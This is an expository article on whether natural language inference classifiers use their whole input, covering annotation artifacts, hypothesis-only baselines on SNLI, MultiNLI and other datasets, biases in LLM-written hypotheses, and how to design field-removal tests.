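# Testing whether natural language inference classifiers use every part of their input

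## What does an NLI classifier do, and why might it ignore part of its input?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An NLI classifier receives a premise, which it must take as given, and a hypothesis, and outputs a label. It can score well on a standard dataset without using the premise, and researchers test for this by removing or replacing parts of the input.

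NLI datasets usually have three labels. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) defines a hypothesis as an entailment if it must be true when the premise is true, a contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither condition applies. Some datasets use only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The table below gives one hypothesis for each of the three labels, using the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The premise and hypotheses come from the instructions for crowd workers in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015).

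| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise does not settle it. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The same dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. |

The contradiction in the last row holds only if both sentences are about the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give a harder case, where one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same boat, but neutral if they are about different boats. Their dataset avoids most of this ambiguity by having both sentences describe a single photograph.

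The label applies to a premise and hypothesis as a pair, so the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" has no label without a premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) say that interesting inference should, at a minimum, depend on the premise as well as the hypothesis.

### What training rewards

Many NLI classifiers are fine-tuned language models that follow a recipe described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). A network first learns from a large body of unlabelled text (books and Wikipedia, for BERT), largely by filling in hidden words. A developer then adds one new output layer and fine-tunes the network, which means training all its parameters, old and new, on labelled examples of the task.

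The separately defined parts of the input, here the premise and the hypothesis, are called fields. BERT takes them as one sequence made up of a special classification token, the first field, a separator token and the second field. Each token also has a learned marker of which field it belongs to. Inside the network, any token can draw on any other, so the classifier can compare the fields word by word, but it doesn't have to.

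The output layer uses only *C*, the final vector at the classification token. It computes the label probabilities as *p* = softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where the weight matrix *W* has one row per label. Training lowers the loss −log *p*(*y*), where *y* is the label in the dataset. This loss depends only on the probability the classifier gives to *y*, regardless of which input fields it used to compute that probability.

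A clue in the hypothesis makes it possible, but not certain, that a classifier will neglect the premise. Suppose that when a particular word appears in the hypothesis, the label is contradiction nine times in ten and each of the other two labels one time in twenty. A classifier that has no information about an item gives each label a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. One that learns only the word's association with the labels cuts its average loss on such items to about 0.39 without using the premise. Training favours that change, but it also favours whatever removes the remaining 0.39. Reading the premise is one way to do so, and memorising the training items is another.

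*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment with the same structure. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the network learned position instead of shape. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal shortcuts, because it comes from the same source as the training data and has the same regularity.

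### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

Many of the regularities in NLI data come from how people wrote the hypotheses. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and had them write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became hypotheses. About 2,500 workers took part, and the corpus has 570,152 pairs. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) in much the same way from a wider range of text. It has 433,000 pairs from 387 workers, with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction.

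Writers produce one hypothesis per label for every caption, so the caption alone gives almost no hint of the answer. The hypothesis can contain hints, because its writer knew the label before writing it.

Bowman and colleagues checked the labels by having four more people label each of about 57,000 pairs. For 98% of these pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but because the labellers saw both sentences, it doesn't show whether anyone needs the premise to find the right label.

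*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes patterns in the hypotheses that people wrote for SNLI. Entailed hypotheses often use generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", probably because making a caption vaguer is a quick way to write something true. Neutral ones often add a modifier, a cause or a purpose that the caption does not mention. Contradictions often use negation, as well as "sleeping", which rules out any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer, with a median of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. All three kinds of wording appear in the hypotheses for a single caption, about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. In the entailed hypothesis, there are "at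 least three people" on the dock; in the neutral one, she sells sticks "to help provide for her family"; and in the contradiction, she is "not taking money" for them.

The instructions may have caused some of this. The sample answers in the table above use "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and the purpose clause "to catch a stick" for neutral. Gururangan and colleagues think these probably primed the workers.

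They call such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning regularities in a dataset that predict the label but are not part of the intended task. Artifacts can occur even when every label is correct. For example, "The man is sleeping" contradicts an SNLI caption about a man who inspects a uniform, but sleeping is mentioned disproportionately often in contradictions. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so each has little effect alone. Together they are enough for a simple text classifier that never sees the premise to label about 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label.

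A classifier can also succeed without a premise by using background knowledge about the world, which is more legitimate than exploiting statistical irregularities in the data. Poliak and colleagues distinguish the two. For example, a reader can accept "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", a hypothesis from a dataset of school science questions, without seeing a premise. This is hardly inference from a text, but it relies on a fact about humans rather than a habit of crowd workers.

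### Premises with several fields

A premise can be longer than one sentence. Whether an action is acceptable, for instance, depends on the rule that applies and on the circumstances. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) collects short narratives that each contain a norm, a situation, an intention and two actions, one that observes the norm and one that breaks it. In one narrative, the norm is that people keep their pets on a leash. James wants to tire out his very energetic border collie. He either walks her on the leash for a full hour or lets her off it to run around as he walks. The classifier receives one of the two actions and must classify it as moral or immoral, relative to the norm if the input includes one.

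In NLI terms, the action is the hypothesis, and the norm, situation and intention together form the premise, although the labels here are moral and immoral. Emelin and colleagues place the context sentences first, then a separator, then the action. The classifier may use only part of this long context. For example, it might use the situation but ignore the norm, since most people know that a loose dog can cause trouble and the pre-training text probably includes that knowledge. A tester therefore has to check each field and combinations of fields, whereas for an ordinary NLI pair it was enough to check the premise.

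Defeasible inference is another task with three fields: a premise, a neutral hypothesis, and an update that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In an example from Srikanth and Rudinger's 2022 paper *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, and the hypothesis is that he is eating. The update that he is browsing a menu makes the hypothesis less likely.

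### Two questions about a field

Whether a classifier can solve the dataset without an input field is a different question from whether a particular trained classifier ignores that field, and the two are easy to confuse.

To answer the question about the dataset, researchers usually use a partial-input baseline, a separate classifier trained and tested with one or more fields removed. A baseline given the hypothesis but not the premise is a hypothesis-only baseline. A high score means that the remaining fields predict the label. The question about the classifier concerns a full-input classifier, which has every field in both training and testing. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that this is a different model from the baseline. Because it learned from different inputs, it may have learned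 a different rule.

An artifact is a feature of the dataset that any classifier might pick up. A shortcut is a decision rule that a trained classifier has learned and that relies on such an artifact. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) likewise lists weaknesses of data and weaknesses of models separately. It also distinguishes a trained model from its architecture, since a fault that comes from the training data need not appear in a network of the same design trained on different data.

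Srikanth and Rudinger imagine a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways if the relevant context is missing, but may still learn to do the task properly if it is included.

Srikanth and Rudinger found that their full-input classifier used the premise even though SNLI is largely solvable without it. In one of their test items, the SNLI premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field. The hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," so the label is contradiction. Suppose that a hypothesis-only baseline gets this right without needing the premise, perhaps because workers who need a false statement often choose an odd setting. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premise so that the girl rides the ox through the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment, and left the hypothesis unchanged.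 A classifier that ignores the premise would have to repeat its old answer. Their classifier gave the new label for 90% of the fifty items that they edited from contradiction to entailment, all of which a hypothesis-only baseline or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly before the edit.

### Checking claims and actions

Outside the benchmarks, people use NLI classifiers to check claims against evidence. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use one to find statements in a language model's answer that the source text does not support. Their system splits the answer into single claims and cuts the source into chunks of five different sizes. Each claim *c* is a hypothesis, each chunk *k* is a premise, and the score of a claim is

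max over *k* of P(entailment | *k*, *c*) − max over *k* of P(contradiction | *k*, *c*).

If the classifier ignored its premise, neither probability would vary with *k*. The score would reduce to P(entailment | *c*) − P(contradiction | *c*), which depends only on the wording of the claim, whatever source the user supplies. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, also includes a method that uses the claim as hypothesis and the most relevant passage as premise. Both systems rely on classifiers whose training data includes MultiNLI, which is reason enough to test them for shortcuts, though it doesn't prove that either has learned one.

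A fact-checking classifier should change its verdict when the evidence changes. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until she won in July 2019. Schuster and colleagues found that "failed to" goes with the label "refutes" 88% of the time in the training set of FEVER, a large dataset of claims and evidence. A classifier that relied on this phrase would have wrongly rejected the Halep claim before her win, and would have been right to reject it afterwards only by luck. They then wrote new pairs of claim and evidence so that no phrase in the claim favoured either label. Three classifiers that had scored above 80% on the original pairs scored below 60% on the new ones. Part of that drop may have another cause, because some of the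 new pairs contain statements that are false in the real world, such as that Aristotle never visited Athens.

Systems that check conduct against written rules may ignore the rule, just as an NLI classifier may ignore the evidence. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) describe a rule that requires deletion of personal data within ninety days and a case in which someone kept the data for four hundred. A deployed guard model, a classifier that screens text for violations, flags the case. It also flags the case when the rule is replaced with an unrelated one or removed. If the retention limit rose to five hundred days, the case would comply, but a guard that goes by the case alone would still flag it. Some of the guards in the audit never receive the rule, so their failure to respond to it is a limit of scope. Latent Policy Guard does receive the rule,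 and it cites the position of the governing clause correctly 91 to 95% of the time. Yet when Sadhu and colleagues swapped the violated rule for its permissive counterpart, this guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

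## How well can a classifier do when it sees only the hypothesis?

On SNLI, hypothesis-only baselines get 63% to 72% of labels right, depending on the type of classifier, while the majority baseline gets about 34%. On other datasets, the gain over the majority baseline ranges from zero to about 60 points. These scores describe the datasets and do not show whether a classifier that sees the full input takes the same shortcuts.

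### From story endings to NLI

The Story Cloze task inspired Poliak and colleagues. In it, a system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses the right ending from two candidate fifth sentences. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at his work, and she tells him to grow up. In the right ending she finds him charming and gives him a second chance, while in the wrong one he is happy about the rejection. To prevent easy answers, the task's designers had the same crowd worker write both endings to a story, so that a system could not tell them apart by the writer's personal style. Nine baselines scored close to chance.

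Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a linear classifier that did well using only the style of the story endings. Its features were sentence length, four-character sequences, and sequences of up to five words in which part-of-speech tags replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Given one ending at a time, it correctly labeled 64.5% as right or wrong, compared with 50% by chance. The actual task supplies one right and one wrong ending, so when the classifier gave both the same label, Schwartz and colleagues reversed the less probable label. This raised accuracy to 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best published system. Cai, Tu and Gimpel got 72.5% in the same year, also from the endings alone. Gururangan and colleagues later described such results as state of the art, which slightly overstates them. Schwartz and colleagues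 set a record of 75.2%, but only by using a neural language model that takes the story as input.

Wrong endings were a little shorter than right ones and had fewer pronouns and more negative words, such as "hates". The same people evidently wrote differently when they had to produce an ending that made no sense.

SNLI's crowd workers also wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, and as a result hypothesis-only models do well on SNLI. Potts, in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, credits this observation to Leonid Keselman's 2016 course project. Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman's unpublished report on the project, *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, mainly studied whether image features help NLI classifiers, and gave the weakness in SNLI as an additional finding. Three papers reported the effect at about the same time in 2018, one by Poliak and colleagues, one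 by Gururangan and colleagues, and Tsuchiya's *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*.

### Ten datasets, made in three ways

Poliak and colleagues adapted InferSent, a competitive NLI network of the time. InferSent runs a recurrent network over each sentence in both directions, producing a vector at every word. It then keeps the largest value in each dimension to get one vector for the sentence, and a small classifier predicts the label from the premise and hypothesis vectors. Poliak and colleagues trained the classifier on the hypothesis vector alone.

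They did this for ten datasets, grouped by how the pairs were created. In elicited datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In judged datasets, the hypotheses came from rules, other captions or exam questions, and people only supplied the labels. Recast datasets are automatic conversions of data from other language tasks. The table gives test set accuracy in percent, except for the two MultiNLI baselines, which are for the development set because the test labels were not public.

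| Dataset | How made | Labelled pairs (rounded) | Hypothesis-only | Majority | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 | 80.6 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | – |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 77.3 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
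| Add-one RTE | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The hypothesis-only baseline beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. On SNLI, it doubled the majority baseline's score. On SPR (Semantic Proto-Roles), it beat the best published result, which came from a system with access to the premise.

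The SPR score probably comes from knowledge of the world. SPR hypotheses state a property of a participant in an event, for example "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The baseline correctly accepted the hypothesis that experts were sentient and rejected the hypothesis that a campaign was. It failed on subjects such as "Some" or "Each side", which don't show what kind of thing is meant.

In FN+ (FrameNet Plus), the clue to the label seems to be grammar. The dataset's makers created each hypothesis by replacing one word of a sentence with a supposed paraphrase. "That is the way the system works" could become "That is the way the framework works", which follows from the original, or "That is the way the system creations", which is ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues examined a sample of hypotheses that the baseline had labelled correctly. Of the fifty labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical,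 compared with 20% of the fifty labelled as not entailed.

On the other four datasets, the baseline gave the majority label every time. Their hypotheses may still contain enough information to predict the label, as Definite Pronoun Resolution (DPR) shows. A DPR premise contains a pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces it with one of the candidates, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The hypothesis repeats everything else in the premise, so a person could answer from the hypothesis alone. The baseline scored at chance, but so did the best system given both sentences. Neither had learned the task, so the baseline's score doesn't show how well a better classifier could do with only the hypotheses.

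Dataset size may also explain the difference. These four datasets each have about 10,000 pairs or fewer, while the six where the baseline gained each have 25,000 or more. A classifier may need many examples to learn weak clues.

Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI with SICK has the same difficulty. He used Naive Bayes, which chooses the label *y* that maximises

P(*y*) × P(*x*₁ | *y*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *y*),

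where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the words of the hypothesis. It got 63.3% on SNLI, against 34.3% for the majority baseline. On SICK both scored 56.7%, since the classifier answered "neutral" for all but eight of the 4,927 test items. The two datasets are otherwise much alike. Both draw on captions from the same photo collection, and their sentences are of similar length. But people wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while hand-crafted rules produced the sentences in SICK, and Tsuchiya suggests that this may be the cause. However, SICK also has only 4,500 training pairs, against 549,367 in SNLI.

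A small dataset with human-written hypotheses helps to separate the two explanations. MedNLI takes its premises from the records of intensive care patients, and physicians wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, as crowd workers did for SNLI. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words, on only the hypotheses from MedNLI's 11,232 training pairs. It got 62.6% of the test items right, against 33.3% for always giving one label. A hypothesis-only classifier can therefore score far above that baseline on a small dataset, although MedNLI has more than twice as many training pairs as SICK. Together with the high scores on SNLI and MultiNLI, this result makes authorship the more likely cause.

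The physicians' habits resembled those of SNLI's crowd workers. To contradict a note about a very sick patient, they often described good health, with phrases such as "normal heart rhythm" or "no history of falls". For neutral hypotheses, they often chose common conditions and behaviours, such as obesity and smoking, that might have caused the problem in the premise. For entailments, they replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for the drug clindamycin. Of the pairs that fit the good-health pattern, 84% are contradictions, but only 45% of those that fit the general-term pattern are entailments.

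When Herlihy and Rudinger gave fastText the premise as well as the hypothesis, its score fell from 63% to 51%. FastText is a bag-of-words model and cannot compare two texts well, so the premise probably acted as noise. A full-input score is therefore a fair comparison only if the classifier can relate the premise to the hypothesis.

### Words that give the label away

To find the clues in the hypotheses, Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word *w* and label *l*,

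p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*).

"Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference" calculates, for each word and label, the share of the word's occurrences that are in hypotheses with that label. It calls a word with a high share for one label a give-away word. In SNLI, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, and its share for contradiction is 0.88, or about 95 occurrences. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" therefore gets about 95 of the 108 cases right, while guessing at random among the three labels would get about 36.

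The word "Humans" has the same value, 0.88, for entailment, but it occurs only eight times. A rule based on it gets seven cases right instead of two or three, which hardly affects the overall score. Poliak and colleagues therefore sorted their lists of give-away words by frequency. They also left out words that occur fewer than five times. A word that occurs once always has a value of 1 for some label.

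Three of the ten contradiction words on their SNLI list are forms of "sleep", and four others express absence ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty"). By contrast, nearly all the top words on the list for MPE (Multiple Premise Entailment), where the baseline gained nothing, have values between 0.5 and 0.67, and they include ordinary words such as "sitting", "woman" and "field".

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

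PMI(*w*, *l*) = log [ p(*w*, *l*) / (p(*w*) p(*l*)) ] = log [ p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) ].

For any one label, this ranks words in the same order as p(*l* | *w*). But Gururangan and colleagues first added 100 to every count, which changes the order by pulling the estimates for rare words towards the average. With the numbers above, "sleeping" would go from 0.88 to (95 + 100) / (108 + 300), or about 0.48, and "Humans" to (7 + 100) / (8 + 300), or about 0.35, barely more than a third.

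Gururangan and colleagues list "some", "something" and "various" among the entailment words in MultiNLI, and "because", "popular" and "many" among the neutral words. Contradictions again tend to contain negation. These patterns resemble those in SNLI, without the vocabulary about dogs and outdoor scenes that came from its photographs. Gururangan and colleagues also give examples of contradictions that take little effort to write. For a caption about an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge, the hypothesis is "Nobody wears a cap". For another about three dogs on a racetrack, the hypothesis replaces the dogs with cats.

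Entailed hypotheses in SNLI may be shorter than neutral ones partly because some workers wrote them just by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

Potts counts negation as an artifact, even though negating a statement is the natural way to contradict it. He argues that someone could build a dataset in which negation is associated with the other labels, and that people would have no trouble with it, but a classifier that had learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction would fail.

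### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues also used fastText as their hypothesis-only baseline. Its accuracy was 67% on SNLI, 53.9% on the MultiNLI test set with the same genres as the training data, and 52.3% on the one with new genres. Always guessing the most common label gets about 35% on MultiNLI.

They then used fastText's answers to divide each test set into an "easy" subset, which held the items it had labelled correctly without the premise, and a "hard" subset, which held the rest. They trained three full-input classifiers on the whole training set and scored them on both subsets. Tsuchiya split SNLI in the same way with his Naive Bayes classifier, then tested two networks built from LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. The table shows accuracy in percent.

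| Full-input classifier | Dataset | Who made the split | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel LSTM | SNLI | Tsuchiya | 76.8 | 87.8 | 57.8 |
| Sequential LSTM | SNLI | Tsuchiya | 81.4 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| DAM | SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| DIIN | SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
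| DAM | MultiNLI (matched) | Gururangan and colleagues | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | MultiNLI (matched) | Gururangan and colleagues | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | MultiNLI (matched) | Gururangan and colleagues | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Every classifier scored at least twenty points lower on the hard items than on the easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that these classifiers rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The first conclusion is less safe than the second, because the hard items are those the hypothesis-only baseline gets wrong, and a classifier that had learned only the same clues would score zero on them. DIIN, the best of the three, scored 72.7% on SNLI's hard items, so it must have used the premise.

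Tsuchiya also tested his two trained networks, without retraining them, on premises in which every word was replaced with a symbol for an unknown word. The parallel LSTM still got 66.0% of the easy items right, but only 33.7% of the hard ones, which is chance level. The network had clearly learned to classify some items from the hypothesis alone. But a premise made entirely of unknown words is an unusual input, so the result doesn't establish what the network does with a normal one.

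The hard subsets are useful for testing, but Gururangan and colleagues warn against cleaning the training data in the same way. Removing all the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a new artifact that predicts those labels instead. Easy items also include inferences that a classifier ought to learn, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers would rather balance the clues across labels than delete the items that contain them.

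### Questions without passages

Reading comprehension, like NLI, requires a system to combine two inputs, in this case a passage and a question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed the information from each input in turn on five well-known benchmarks, without changing the networks' designs. They replaced each passage's question with a randomly chosen one. They replaced passages with random words, scattering the candidate answers among them where the task required candidates.

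The results varied as widely as those for NLI. The Children's Book Test gives a twenty-sentence extract and asks for a word missing from the next sentence. On its verb questions, a memory network got 55.7% without the extract and 52.5% with it. On its questions about names, a stronger network got 50.6% without the extract and 74.9% with it. On one of the twenty tasks in bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles, the question alone gave 91%, and the question and passage together gave 93%. On another, the passage alone gave 86%.

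On two benchmarks, models needed both the question and the passage to do well. The CNN dataset replaces all names with anonymous markers so that a network can't rely on prior information about people. Accuracy on it fell from 77.8% to 38.3% without the question and to 25.6% without the passage. On SQuAD, F1 fell from 79.1% to 14.8% without the question and to 4.0% without the passage. The SQuAD result is partly due to the format, because every answer is a stretch of the passage and a system without the passage has nothing to copy from.

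Kaushik and Lipton ask that every new dataset come with baselines that see only part of the input, and that papers on new methods report them too. Many new designs of the time were supposed to be better at matching the question to the passage. If researchers never test a network without the question, a gain in accuracy could equally mean that the network is better at guessing the answer from the passage alone.

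### When language models write the hypotheses

If crowd workers' habits are the problem, having a language model write the hypotheses might avoid it. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested this with three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b). They gave each model SNLI's original instructions to crowd workers and had it write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each model's 133,629 pairs and on the human-written pairs for the same premises. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in percent, on new hypotheses from the same source as its training data.

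| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7b | 80 | 86 |
| Llama-2 70b | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 |

Given the same number of pairs, the same classifiers predicted labels from the hypothesis alone far more accurately when models had written the hypotheses than when people had. Wrong labels don't explain the difference, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI itself (92.7%). They had tried a fourth model, PaLM 2, but dropped it because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

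The main difference is repetition. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. For example, it contradicted a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness with "Two women are swimming in a pool". Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often. Crowd workers also have habits, but there were about 2,500 workers, and their habits varied.

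Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, measured how few words a classifier needs to predict the label. With only the ten most informative words as features, Naive Bayes exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three model-written datasets but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

The models' hypotheses also followed some human patterns. They used general words such as "outdoors" and "person" for entailments, and added feelings, intentions or relationships to make a hypothesis neutral. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses got 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's own, but a classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses got only 65% on SNLI. Copying can't explain the similarity, because the models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label. However, some of the words that give away the label, such as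 "There", "catch" and "couch", occur in the sample answers in the instructions, which may have primed the models as they had primed the crowd workers.

These figures are for raw output. Most makers of model-written datasets filter the output or adjust the prompts, and Implied NLI (INLI) is an example of how much this helps. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues built it with Google's Gemini-Pro for *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), to cover statements that a text implies without stating them. It has four labels: implied entailment, explicit entailment, neutral and contradiction. In an early version, the neutral hypotheses were much shorter than the others and the contradictions nearly always contained a negation. Asking for all the hypotheses at once fixed both problems, but hypotheses with different labels still differed in word choice and theme. In the final version, Gemini-Pro starts from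 the implied entailment, changes only the words it must to produce the other three hypotheses, and then paraphrases most of the results.

Havaldar and colleagues then fine-tuned T5-XXL, a large language model, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 59.5% on INLI, compared with 70.9% on SNLI, 64.2% on MultiNLI, and 52.6% and 51.6% on two more recent datasets, ANLI and WANLI. They take this as a sign that INLI has few artifacts. But INLI has four equally frequent labels, so its majority baseline is 25%, and T5-XXL's gain of 34.5 points over that baseline is close to its gain of about 37 on SNLI. The prompts removed the clues that Havaldar and colleagues had noticed, but T5-XXL evidently used others.

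The score also depends on the classifier. Given only the hypotheses in MultiNLI, T5-XXL scored about ten points higher than fastText did in 2018 and almost nine points higher than InferSent. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, and a dataset that looked fairly clean with an older classifier may look worse with a newer one.

Researchers have also used the hypothesis-only baseline in training. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trains a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI, then trains a full-input classifier on the same pairs, giving less weight to those on which the first classifier is confident.

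## How is a field-removal test designed and run?

A field-removal test measures how well a classifier can do on a dataset without a given field. The tester trains a partial-input baseline and compares its score with those of the majority baseline and a full-input classifier. When the input has several fields, the tester must also choose which combinations to try, because a field that is useless alone may be necessary together with another.

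### The steps

*An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) uses "ablation study" to mean removing input features or parts of a model to learn what each contributes. A hypothesis-only baseline is an ablation study of a dataset. The first four steps below come from *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019). The last two are comparisons needed to interpret the score.

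1. Choose which fields to keep.
2. Reduce every item in the training set and the test set to those fields. The labels and the division into training and test items stay the same.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.
5. Compare its score with the majority baseline. Any reliable gain comes from the fields that remain.
6. Compare its score with that of a full-input classifier of the same type, trained on the same items. The gap is what the missing fields add for that type of classifier.

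When the network is pre-trained, training it "from scratch" means starting from the pre-trained weights. Mathew, for example, builds a hypothesis-only baseline from ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model. A network already fine-tuned on the full input is not a valid starting point, since its weights reflect the field that the test is supposed to exclude.

On SNLI, the BERT-based classifier that Feng and colleagues trained got 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. The hypothesis alone therefore beats the majority baseline by 36 points, and the premise adds another 18. In *Reading Why* (2026), a weaker model that treats each sentence as a bag of words got 64.8% on the same data from the hypothesis alone and at most 65.7% from both sentences. The premise seems to add less than one point because this model, like fastText on MedNLI, compares two texts poorly.

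### Four combinations of training and test input

Elazar and colleagues distinguish four set-ups by what the classifier sees in training and what it sees in testing.

| Training input | Test input | Name | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Full-input classifier | Performance on the dataset, with no indication of which fields matter |
| Partial | Partial | Partial-input baseline | How well the remaining fields predict the label |
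| Full | Partial | Test-time removal | How one trained classifier reacts when a field is missing |
| Full | Replaced | Field replacement | Whether one trained classifier's answer depends on what the field contains |

In one example, the premise is "The other men shuffled" and the hypothesis is "The other men were shuffled around". In test-time removal, a classifier trained on pairs gets only the hypothesis. In field replacement, it gets the same hypothesis with an unrelated premise, "The dog barked", and should now answer neutral.

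The partial-input baseline is the only one of these scores that measures a property of the dataset. Test-time removal and field replacement both measure how a particular trained classifier behaves, but test-time removal has a serious flaw.

### Why removal at test time alone misleads

Removing a field only at test time requires no new training. However, a classifier trained only on complete items may then fail because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because it has lost information it needs.

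The clearest measurement of this effect comes from image classification. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. A network trained on normal images classified 76.7% of normal images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on altered images classified 63.5% of such images correctly. Removing the pixels only at test time therefore lowered accuracy by about 76 points, of which only about 13 were due to the lost information.

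Removing inputs at test time can make even useless ones look important. Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset in which only four of sixteen features were informative about the label, and they deleted the twelve uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began to delete the informative features.

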